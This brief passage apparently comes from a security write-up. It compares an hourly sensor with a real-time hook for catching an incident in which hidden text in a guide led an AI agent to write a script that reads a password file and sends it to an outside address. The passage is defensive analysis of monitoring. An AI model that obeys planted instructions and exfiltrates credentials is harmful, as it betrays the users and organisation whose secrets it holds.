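An hourly sensor that ran at 11:00 would have collected the log 54 minutes after the upload. At 10:05, a hook could have prevented the theft by recognising the hidden text in the guide. If it missed the text, it could still have blocked the agent a minute later, when the agent tried to create a script to read a file of passwords and send it to an outside address.
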